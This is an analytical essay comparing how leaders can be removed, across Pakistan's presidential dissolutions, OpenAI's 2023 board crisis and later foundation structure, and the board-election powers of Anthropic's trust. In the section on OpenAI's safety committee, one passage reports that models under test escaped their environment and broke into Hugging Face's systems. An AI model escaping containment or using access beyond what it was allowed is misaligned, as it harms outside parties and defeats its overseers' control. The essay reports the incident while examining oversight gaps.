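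If so, he judged the court well. Its Chief Justice, Sajjad Ali Shah, had clashed with Bhutto over those appointments, although she had promoted him over more senior judges. The court had to decide whether her defiance of its own ruling helped to justify her dismissal, and it ruled against her by six to one. Sharif won the election by a landslide.

The timing of the rulings also mattered.

| Dissolution | First ruling | Election date | Result |
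|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 1988 | 27 September 1988 | November 1988 | Unlawful, but Assembly not restored |
| 6 August 1990 | 14 October 1990 | 24 October 1990 | Lawful |
| 18 April 1993 | 26 May 1993 | 14 July 1993, cancelled | Unlawful, Assembly restored |
| 5 November 1996 | 29 January 1997 | 3 February 1997 | Lawful |

In 1990 and 1997 the first ruling came days before the election, so restoring the Assembly would have meant calling off the vote. Timing does not fully explain the outcomes, because the courts had about seven weeks before the election in both 1988 and 1993 but restored the Assembly only in 1993. McGirk mentions reports that the army had promised to respect the 1993 verdict, which may have made it easier for the judges to restore the Assembly.

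### A way out short of a coup

The judges who upheld the Eighth Amendment in January 1997 thought Article 58(2)(b) protected democracy. In the Supreme Court of Pakistan's *Mahmood Khan Achakzai and others versus Federation of Pakistan and others* (1997), Sajjad Ali Shah wrote that it merely balanced the president's powers against the prime minister's, and that it had "shut the door on Martial Law forever". Pakistan had not had a coup since 1977. He added that three parliaments had implicitly accepted the article by leaving it in place. That inference is weak, since Bhutto had lacked the votes to repeal it and Sharif had lost office soon after proposing repeal.

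Sharif now had the votes to remove ground (b), and in April 1997 both houses did so in about four hours by passing the Thirteenth Amendment. In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf overthrew him. When the Supreme Court ruled on the coup in 2000, Chief Justice Irshad Hasan Khan wrote that Article 58(2)(b) could probably have prevented it, because without the article the constitution offered no remedy for the crisis. This was hardly a detached assessment, since the judges had by then taken a new oath under Musharraf's orders and were explaining why they accepted his takeover.

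The argument still deserves weight. While the article was in force, presidents removed four governments and voters chose a successor each time, which is much better than military rule. But in 1993 the threat of a second dismissal helped to create the deadlock, and the army chief ended it. The 1999 coup followed Sharif's attempt to replace Musharraf as head of the army. Even with the power to dismiss Sharif before the coup, the president would have had to be willing to use it, and Sharif had chosen him.

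Musharraf revived the article by decree in 2002, and parliament confirmed it in the Seventeenth Amendment at the end of 2003. The new version required the president to refer a dissolution to the Supreme Court within 15 days, and the court to give a final decision within another 30, well before the 90-day limit for an election. The deadlines addressed the problem of late review, but ground (b) remained as vague as before. No president used the revived power, so the deadlines were never tested.

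In 2010 the Eighteenth Amendment removed ground (b) again. According to the text published by Justice Project Pakistan, the president may now dissolve the Assembly without advice only if a vote of no confidence has passed and a session has shown that no other member commands a majority.

### Drafting lessons from the four dissolutions

The drafters narrowed Zia's proposal in 1985, but their added words restrained hardly anyone, because almost any serious failing of a government could be presented as a breakdown of constitutional rule. Kerr's ground in 1975 was disputed but easy to check. In Pakistan the president himself judged whether the ground existed, and in 1993 he was judging a prime minister who wanted to abolish the dismissal power. The same Act also gave him a narrower power, but this made no difference because he was free to use the broader one.

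The article also gave opposition leaders a reason to encourage its use. None of the dismissed prime ministers won the election that followed, and both Bhutto in 1993 and Sharif in 1996 offered the president their support before he acted. Neither had to win a vote of no confidence or wait for the Assembly's five-year term to end. No Assembly elected between 1985 and 1993 completed its term.

A precise rule made the Supreme Court's task easier in April 2022. Prime Minister Imran Khan, facing a vote of no confidence, advised the president to dissolve the Assembly, although the constitution bars a prime minister from doing so once members have given notice of such a vote. The court could therefore rule without judging how well he had governed. Dawn's *Supreme Court restores National Assembly, orders no-confidence vote* reported that all five judges declared the dissolution void. They restored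 the Assembly within days and ordered the vote to go ahead, and Khan lost it.

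## OpenAI, November 2023: a board dismisses its chief executive, who returns

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By late the following Tuesday the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Pakistan's Supreme Court had restored Nawaz Sharif as prime minister in 1993, but no court ordered Altman's return, and lawyers who later examined his dismissal concluded that the board had acted within its powers. The directors gave way because almost all the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had promised to hire them.

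### A nonprofit in control

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, and by 2023 Microsoft had committed as much as 13 billion dollars. The nonprofit's board governed everything OpenAI did, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a seat on it. In the statement announcing Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) pointed out that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

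A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders could vote these directors out. They could put the mission ahead of profit, and they had broad discretion to dismiss the chief executive, although he sat on the board with them.

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman, were close colleagues. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. If Altman and Brockman voted together, all four other members had to agree to remove Altman, because three votes would produce a tie.

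### The case against Altman

Much of what is known about the board's preparations comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* contains part of his testimony. He said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened after several members left the board in quick succession.

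The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo using a form of disappearing email. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

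Kerr had kept quiet in 1975 for a similar reason. The directors' fear had some basis. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival. Sutskever testified that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and had at one point supported the idea. If she had left, Altman's critics would have lost one of their four votes.

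Secrecy also made the evidence harder to check. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Some of the memo's claims were things Murati said other people had told her, and he did not ask those people. The memo suggested witnesses the directors might interview, but he could not recall any discussion of doing so. Sutskever said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

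### Friday to Sunday

The four directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director on 17 November. The only reason they gave in their public statement was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said had hindered its work. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay as president, but he resigned. They named Murati interim chief executive and predicted "a seamless transition" while they searched for a permanent one.

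Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of the dismissal. He testified in May 2026 that a director should have contacted him first, because he headed OpenAI's largest investor, and that the board did not give him clear answers afterwards. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* quotes his criticism of how the board handled the dismissal.

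On Saturday, Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) cited a report that the dismissal had put a sale of employees' shares in doubt. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many employees were weeks away from selling shares, while the independent directors held no equity.

Within two days of dismissing Altman, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. The board had apparently not examined the idea before. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board about the proposal that weekend and that they then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Sutskever remembered the other directors as more supportive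 than he was, and Toner as the most supportive. In a public reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger.

By Sunday Murati, Altman's first successor, was planning to rehire him and Brockman, according to *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023). Altman spent the day at OpenAI's offices and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge. That night the directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, which had begun making contingency plans almost as soon as it heard of the dismissal, committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

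### The staff letter

By Monday morning more than 500 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. The signatories objected to how the board had carried out the dismissal and to its replacement of Murati against the advice of the company's executives. They concluded that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

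Sutskever was one of them. He had apologised publicly that morning for his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. After he changed sides, three of the four remaining directors still supported the dismissal, which was enough to keep it in force.

The signatories also alleged that the board had said destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. By his account, Toner replied, in substance, that it would be consistent. Directors of a nonprofit can hold that view because their first duty is not to its funders. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme situations in which Toner would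 be right, but that this was not one of them.

Investors were considering legal action to force the board to reverse its decision, although the one who spoke of suing did not specify a claim. OpenAI customers who wanted an alternative were contacting Anthropic and another developer, Cohere, and rivals were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Nadella said he would keep backing Altman whether Altman worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Jones (2023) reported in *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* that Nadella also wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed and told an interviewer that "surprises are bad".

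### The terms of Altman's return

Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached a deal for Altman to replace OpenAI's second interim chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct, and neither he nor Brockman returned to the board immediately. Murati became chief technology officer again. Microsoft gained a place at board meetings for the first time, as a non-voting observer.

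The share sale resumed, and Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors would buy up to a billion dollars of stock, possibly more. Altman told staff in a message published by OpenAI that the company had lost no employees or customers.

As a result of the dismissal, Altman lost his board seat until March 2024 and OpenAI investigated him, which it might never have done otherwise. But in exchange, the directors who had doubted him gave up most of their power over him, and he had some say in who replaced them. In texts shown at the trial, Altman discussed possible new directors with Nadella and other Microsoft executives. Nadella objected to two candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in 2024. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified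 that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions in March 2024, but not the full report.

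The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman. They also accepted that the statement of 17 November accurately described the directors' reasons. The cause was a loss of trust in Altman, not concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers. Taylor told reporters that the board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

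The lawyers were more critical of how the directors had removed Altman. The board had hurried, told none of the people most affected in advance, held no full inquiry and given Altman no chance to respond. The directors had expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

The summary also includes the finding, which Altman's supporters rely on, that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means the board did not have to dismiss him, not that it was wrong to do so. A board that needs no cause to dismiss its chief executive may reasonably remove one whom another board would reasonably keep. Taylor and Summers were not neutral, since both owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too removed from the investigation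 to judge it.

Based on the findings, the new board endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and returned him to the board. It also created a whistleblower hotline and strengthened its rules on conflicts of interest.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

Kerr dismissed Whitlam on a disputed ground and his decision held, while a board with a clear legal power gave way in five days.

One difference was that Kerr published his reasons on the day and anyone could check them, whereas OpenAI's directors published one phrase about conversations that only they had witnessed. Staff and investors could imagine anything from fraud to a personal quarrel, and McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The board had a reason to withhold details, because they would have exposed Murati, its main source, who was now running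 the company.

Even so, fuller reasons might not have saved the decision. Murati had supplied the evidence against Altman and Sutskever had written it down, so they knew the case better than almost anyone. Both still supported his return once the company seemed likely to fall apart. A longer statement would therefore probably not have changed many minds among the other signatories.

The successor mattered more, because a caretaker who agrees with the people resisting a dismissal cannot complete it, however well qualified. Fraser had his own reasons to see Whitlam's dismissal through, but the OpenAI board's first choice tried to bring Altman back within two days. Its second, Shear, took over late on a Sunday, leading employees who had not asked for him. Altman later thanked Shear for a "key and constructive role" in arranging Altman's return.

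The board also offered no next step. Whitlam's supporters had an election, which gave them a lawful way to return him to office and a date when the dispute would end. OpenAI's employees had no such process, so they organised what amounted to their own vote, a letter threatening to resign. A formal staff vote would not have helped the directors, since 97 per cent of employees had signed the letter. An outside inquiry might have helped. If the directors had suspended Altman and commissioned the investigation in November, employees would have had a reason to wait. Instead, the directors dismissed him without a full inquiry, and WilmerHale started work only after he returned.

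The decisive difference from the Australian case was probably that OpenAI's employees could leave. Australia's public servants worked for whichever ministers held office, and no rival government could offer them the same work. OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers and engineers, and Microsoft offered to hire them all. Microsoft could have gone on developing AI even if OpenAI had collapsed. It supplied the computing power, and Nadella testified that he had made sure it had access to the intellectual property the partnership produced.

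If the employees had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI, but the work it existed to govern would have moved to a company run for shareholders. This weakens the argument that letting OpenAI collapse could have served its mission. Closing a dangerous project might serve that mission, but in this case the same people would have continued the work with much of the same technology, outside the board's control.

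Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing a letter is easy, and on Monday night the three directors were still prepared to test the threat. But testing it meant risking the company, and each day of waiting gave customers and researchers more reason to go elsewhere. Delay posed no comparable risk to Kerr once he had dissolved parliament, because the country's administration kept working through the campaign.

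The number of people holding the power also mattered. Kerr decided alone, so no colleague could change sides. The board could dismiss Altman only while four members agreed, and one of them publicly regretted the decision on the third day. The four relied largely on the same evidence from the same source, so their agreement provided less of the assurance that should come from having to convince several people.

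### Whether the board was simply wrong

A simpler explanation is that the directors made a bad decision and had to correct it. Altman had built a very successful company, nearly all his staff wanted him back, and the new board unanimously endorsed him. According to Quartz (2026), he told the jury in 2026 that the old board had given little reason for firing him beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming with it. Nadella suspected that "jealousies" might have played a part. Sutskever also had a personal stake in his accusations, since one complaint in his memo was that Altman had told him and another senior researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

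But the testimony makes the board's case look stronger than its one-sentence explanation did at the time. Toner told the court that the dismissal had no single cause and followed a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). In a deposition, McCauley spoke of repeated crises and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (Piedmont Exedra). Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

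In the most specific allegation, Futurism reported, Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same incident, involving a model called GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. The allegation seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that the decision to dismiss Altman did not arise from safety concerns. Both can be true if the directors were worried about being misled over a safety process and did not think the model itself was dangerous.

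Misleading a nonprofit board is serious in itself, because directors who meet only occasionally depend on the chief executive for information. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk, told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers hoped to prove, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but the principle is hard to dispute.

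The directors therefore had a plausible ground for dismissal, supported by sworn evidence from senior colleagues, but they had not investigated it well enough to be confident. Sutskever's and Murati's accounts are also less independent than they seem, because most of his evidence came from her. A fairer process might have led the directors to keep Altman, or given them a case that more people would have accepted.

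Neither conclusion explains why he returned so soon. Employees signed the letter without having seen the memo, and the directors gave in more than three months before WilmerHale reported. The outcome depended mainly on whom employees were willing to work for. The strength of the case also mattered, since overwhelming proof of something like theft might have turned the staff against Altman. But a board with a good case that it could not easily show to outsiders would have faced much the same pressure.

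Musk's lawsuit ended without a ruling on its merits or on whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, send up to 150 billion dollars to OpenAI's nonprofit and dismantle its for-profit business, according to Ruwitch (2026). On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, which left Altman in his job.

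## OpenAI since 2025: the foundation, the safety committee and the attorneys general

After Altman's return in 2023, a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI and could dismiss him. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control by turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would be a minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and pressed OpenAI to change the plan. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with the power to choose the company's directors.

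### The foundation's two kinds of shares

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) the day before the restructuring took effect. Under it, the foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. As long as the foundation keeps them, only its board may appoint the company's directors, and the board may also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its public mission or issue more Class N shares. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists most of the same commitments.

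The foundation also received ordinary shares worth about 130 billion dollars, or 26 per cent of the company. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Class N shares would keep the foundation in control of the board even if it sold the whole 26 per cent.

But the ordinary shares do help protect that control. Only the foundation can appoint directors, but according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plan, shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90 per cent of the remaining votes. If the foundation sold its shares, they would need only 67 per cent. Investors could not choose the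 replacements, but a director who put the mission ahead of profit would have more reason to fear removal.

### How Altman could be dismissed today

The foundation cannot dismiss Altman directly, because it has power over the company's directors but not its officers. The company's own board would have to do it, and the restructuring made that harder. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which summarised court documents from David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

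The foundation's board has eleven members, nine of whom, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Altman is the only employee among them, which leaves eight directors who could vote on his dismissal. It could happen in these steps:

1. At least six of the company's eight outside directors vote to dismiss Altman. The company's board then chooses a successor, and the foundation does not have to act.
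2. If fewer than six agree, a majority of the foundation's board removes some of the company directors who want to keep him, or appoints new ones who do not.
3. The company's board, with its new membership, votes again.

Three directors can therefore block a first vote to remove Altman, but a later vote could still succeed. Suppose the eight outside directors split four against four. If the two foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board side with his critics, the critics have six of the foundation's eleven votes. They could then remove two of his supporters from the company's board, which would give the critics four of the six remaining votes, the two-thirds they need. This assumes that the foundation's board decides by simple majority, since the memorandum sets no threshold.

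Kerr also needed two powers in 1975 and used both within four hours. The two OpenAI boards could probably move as fast, because most of the same people would be voting, but Altman sits on both and could rally support between the votes. The memorandum does not require grounds or warning for removing a director. It also does not provide for a caretaker or a referral, so the directors would have to improvise those stages, which went wrong in 2023.

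The columnist Parmy Olson sees little chance of another sudden dismissal. *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (Olson, 2026) describes the current directors as pressing the company harder for investor returns. That makes them less likely to dismiss Altman for neglecting the mission, though it could give them a commercial reason to replace him.

### Stopping a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release without removing anyone. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, a group of staff assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The committee can require further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also promised the committee a contract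 giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said the company had not resisted. His testimony did not establish which models these were or how serious the committee's concerns had been. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell how far that authority extends.

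The safety committee's power to halt a release resembles the Senate's power over supply in 1975. The committee can block a decision by Altman, but he stays in office and can propose the release again with better safeguards. This is often a better remedy than dismissing him, because it deals with the dangerous model and gives employees no reason to leave.

Halting a release is less useful against a chief executive who misleads the committee, because the committee can only stop what it knows about. If a chief executive misled it about a safety review, as Murati accused Altman of misleading her, halting one release would not make the next assurance more reliable. The committee's members would have to persuade the foundation's board to begin removing the chief executive, and Kolter has one of the board's eleven votes.

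The committee also depends on hearing about problems that arise before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not have to stop, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded safeguards. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee in time.

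### The overlap between the boards

A separate body with a dismissal power is most useful when the ordinary board fails to supervise the chief executive. At OpenAI, the same nine people would be judging their own supervision. Altman also sits on the foundation board that would have to act against him, whereas Kerr was outside Whitlam's cabinet.

Directors who sit on both boards also have two sets of duties. They must serve the foundation's mission when they act as its board. On the company's board, they must consider only that mission in safety and security matters, but must also weigh shareholders' interests in other matters. It is unclear which rule covers a vote to dismiss the chief executive. If the dispute were about Altman's honesty rather than safety, as in 2023, the directors might have to consider what his removal would cost investors when they met as the company's board, then disregard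 that cost when they met as the foundation's board.

The attorneys general required annual training on these duties and a majority of independent directors on the company's board, which decides who counts as independent. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

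The attorneys general also required the foundation to have two directors who do not sit on the company's board. Kolter has been one since the restructuring. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive. The deadline for the second was late October 2026, and on 9 September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on aligning AI systems with human interests. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He advises the US government on AI standards, and the foundation said he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters in that job.

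Christiano's record suggests that he would be willing to disagree with Altman. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, describes the appointment as the bare minimum the memorandum required. The appointment did meet only the minimum number, but a second independent vote matters more on a divided board than on a united one, as the four-to-four split shows. Kolter and Christiano also have some security of tenure because they are not company directors, whom shareholders can remove.

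Neither man can do much alone. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The safety committee's members are part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court in Musk's lawsuit that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant only that the foundation does no research. Even so, a foundation that relies on the company for information will find it hard to build a case against the company's chief executive.

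### What the attorneys general could do

Neither attorney general can dismiss Altman. Their authority comes from charity law and is mainly over the foundation. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The California memorandum adds quarterly meetings with senior company staff and twice-yearly meetings with a committee of the foundation's board.

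The foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. The attorney general may hire experts at the foundation's expense to study the proposal but cannot veto it under this provision. If the foundation's directors decided to give up control, perhaps to make OpenAI easier to list on a stock exchange, the attorney general would have three weeks to persuade them not to or go to court.

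Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalties, so a judge would have to decide the remedy for a breach. California relied on what OpenAI had told it when it agreed not to object to the restructuring, and it reserved all its other rights. The attorney general could therefore argue that a serious breach allowed the state to challenge the restructuring, although no court has considered that argument.

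The attorneys general could also sue the foundation's directors for neglecting their duties. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain argued that failing to remove company directors who undermined the mission would count as neglect. In principle, an attorney general could persuade a court to make the foundation change the company's board, which could then dismiss Altman. Each stage would take time, and judges would probably hesitate to find that keeping a successful chief executive was a breach of duty.

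Some of the conditions are easier to enforce than others. Anyone could check whether OpenAI had appointed a second foundation-only director by the deadline, but it is much harder to prove that directors considered "only the Mission" when making a safety decision. Pakistan's courts had the same difficulty with a ground that depended on the president's opinion. Not For Private Gain reviewed the commitments in September 2026 and marked the "only the Mission" commitment as potentially noncompliant because of the Hugging Face incident. But a safety failure can result from bad judgement as well as from putting profit first, and the evidence that would show which happened is inside the company.

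### Staff pressure in 2026

OpenAI's employees have no formal part in any of these steps, although they decided the outcome in 2023. In the autumn of 2026 they also forced Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to drop a plan to give another 25 million dollars to a political group that supports the AI industry. Some researchers had openly criticised the group. Lovely (2026) reported the dispute from internal messages in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

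The researchers have power because they are scarce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that competition for them had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Employees also took credit for OpenAI's support for an AI transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. A company spokesperson said OpenAI's positions came mainly from what it was seeing in its own technology.

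Brockman gave up a donation but kept his job, so the episode is weak evidence that staff could remove an executive. It does show that they can oppose OpenAI's leaders as well as rescue them. If a board dismissed a chief executive over a safety failure that had already angered researchers, a staff threat to leave, like the one that brought Altman back in 2023, could help the board.

The company can still discipline employees who act in small numbers. On 1 October, the day before Curi's report, OpenAI dismissed three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Researchers who wanted to warn the foundation about a chief executive would have to consider whether they might be dismissed for sharing internal documents.

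## Anthropic: a trust that chooses most of the board

OpenAI's foundation shares nine of its eleven directors with the company it controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a similar power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no seats on the company's board. The trust has places for five trustees, and it elects and removes four of the company's seven directors. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the trustees could remove him at any time, according to a Chinese report, 新浪网's *AI巨头CEO自曝：公司治理机构可随时解雇我* (2026).

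Amodei was treating two decisions as one, because only the board can dismiss a chief executive. He also spoke before Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Under the rules Anthropic drew up for the listing, employees can sometimes decide who fills one of the trust's four board seats, and that director's vote could determine whether Amodei keeps his job.

### Why Anthropic set up the trust

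When it announced the trust, Anthropic argued that becoming a public benefit corporation had not made its directors answerable to the public, because the public cannot replace directors who neglect its interests. Anthropic expected AI to have very large effects, from national security risks to economic disruption, on people who had no contract with the company. It therefore created a new kind of shareholder, with votes but no financial stake.

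The trust's votes come from Class T shares, a special class that carries no right to profits. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust could at first elect one of five directors, and gained more seats as time passed or the company raised money. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. In September it merged the trust's 1,000 shares into one share with no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

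*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 denied the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Anthropic had written earlier that it expected them to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and focus on extreme events. They could, for example, make sure that its leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first.

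### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Amodei has no formal vote on who joins. They hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026).

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Another of the five, Paul Christiano, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In October 2026 the trust had one vacancy, and the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had just joined.

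Trustees are more secure than Kerr was in 1975, because Amodei cannot ask anyone to recall them. But they serve one-year terms, so a trustee who wants to act against him must soon seek re-election from colleagues who may disagree.

The trust's independence also depends on its members. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

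### How the trustees could dismiss Amodei

The trust fills four of the seven board seats. In late October 2026, the directors it had chosen were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

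Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would proceed in three steps:

1. They find out whether the directors they have chosen would vote to dismiss Amodei.
2. If some would not, the trustees remove them and elect others.
3. The board votes, and the directors who win the vote choose a successor.

Directors have their own legal duties and could not simply follow the trustees' orders, so the trustees would need to find people who agreed with them. The table assumes that a simple majority of the directors at the meeting is enough, and that the three directors whom the trust did not choose all support Amodei.

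| Board | Trust directors who want to dismiss him | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | Four | 4 to 3 | Dismissed |
| All seven seats filled | Three | 3 to 4 | Stays |
| One trust seat empty | Three | 3 to 3 | Stays |
| One trust seat empty, Amodei absent | Three | 3 to 2 | Dismissed |

Kreps had already left when Amodei spoke to Bloomberg, so directors elected by the trust held three of the six filled seats. The trustees could have ended the even split by electing a fourth, but they had not done so by late October.

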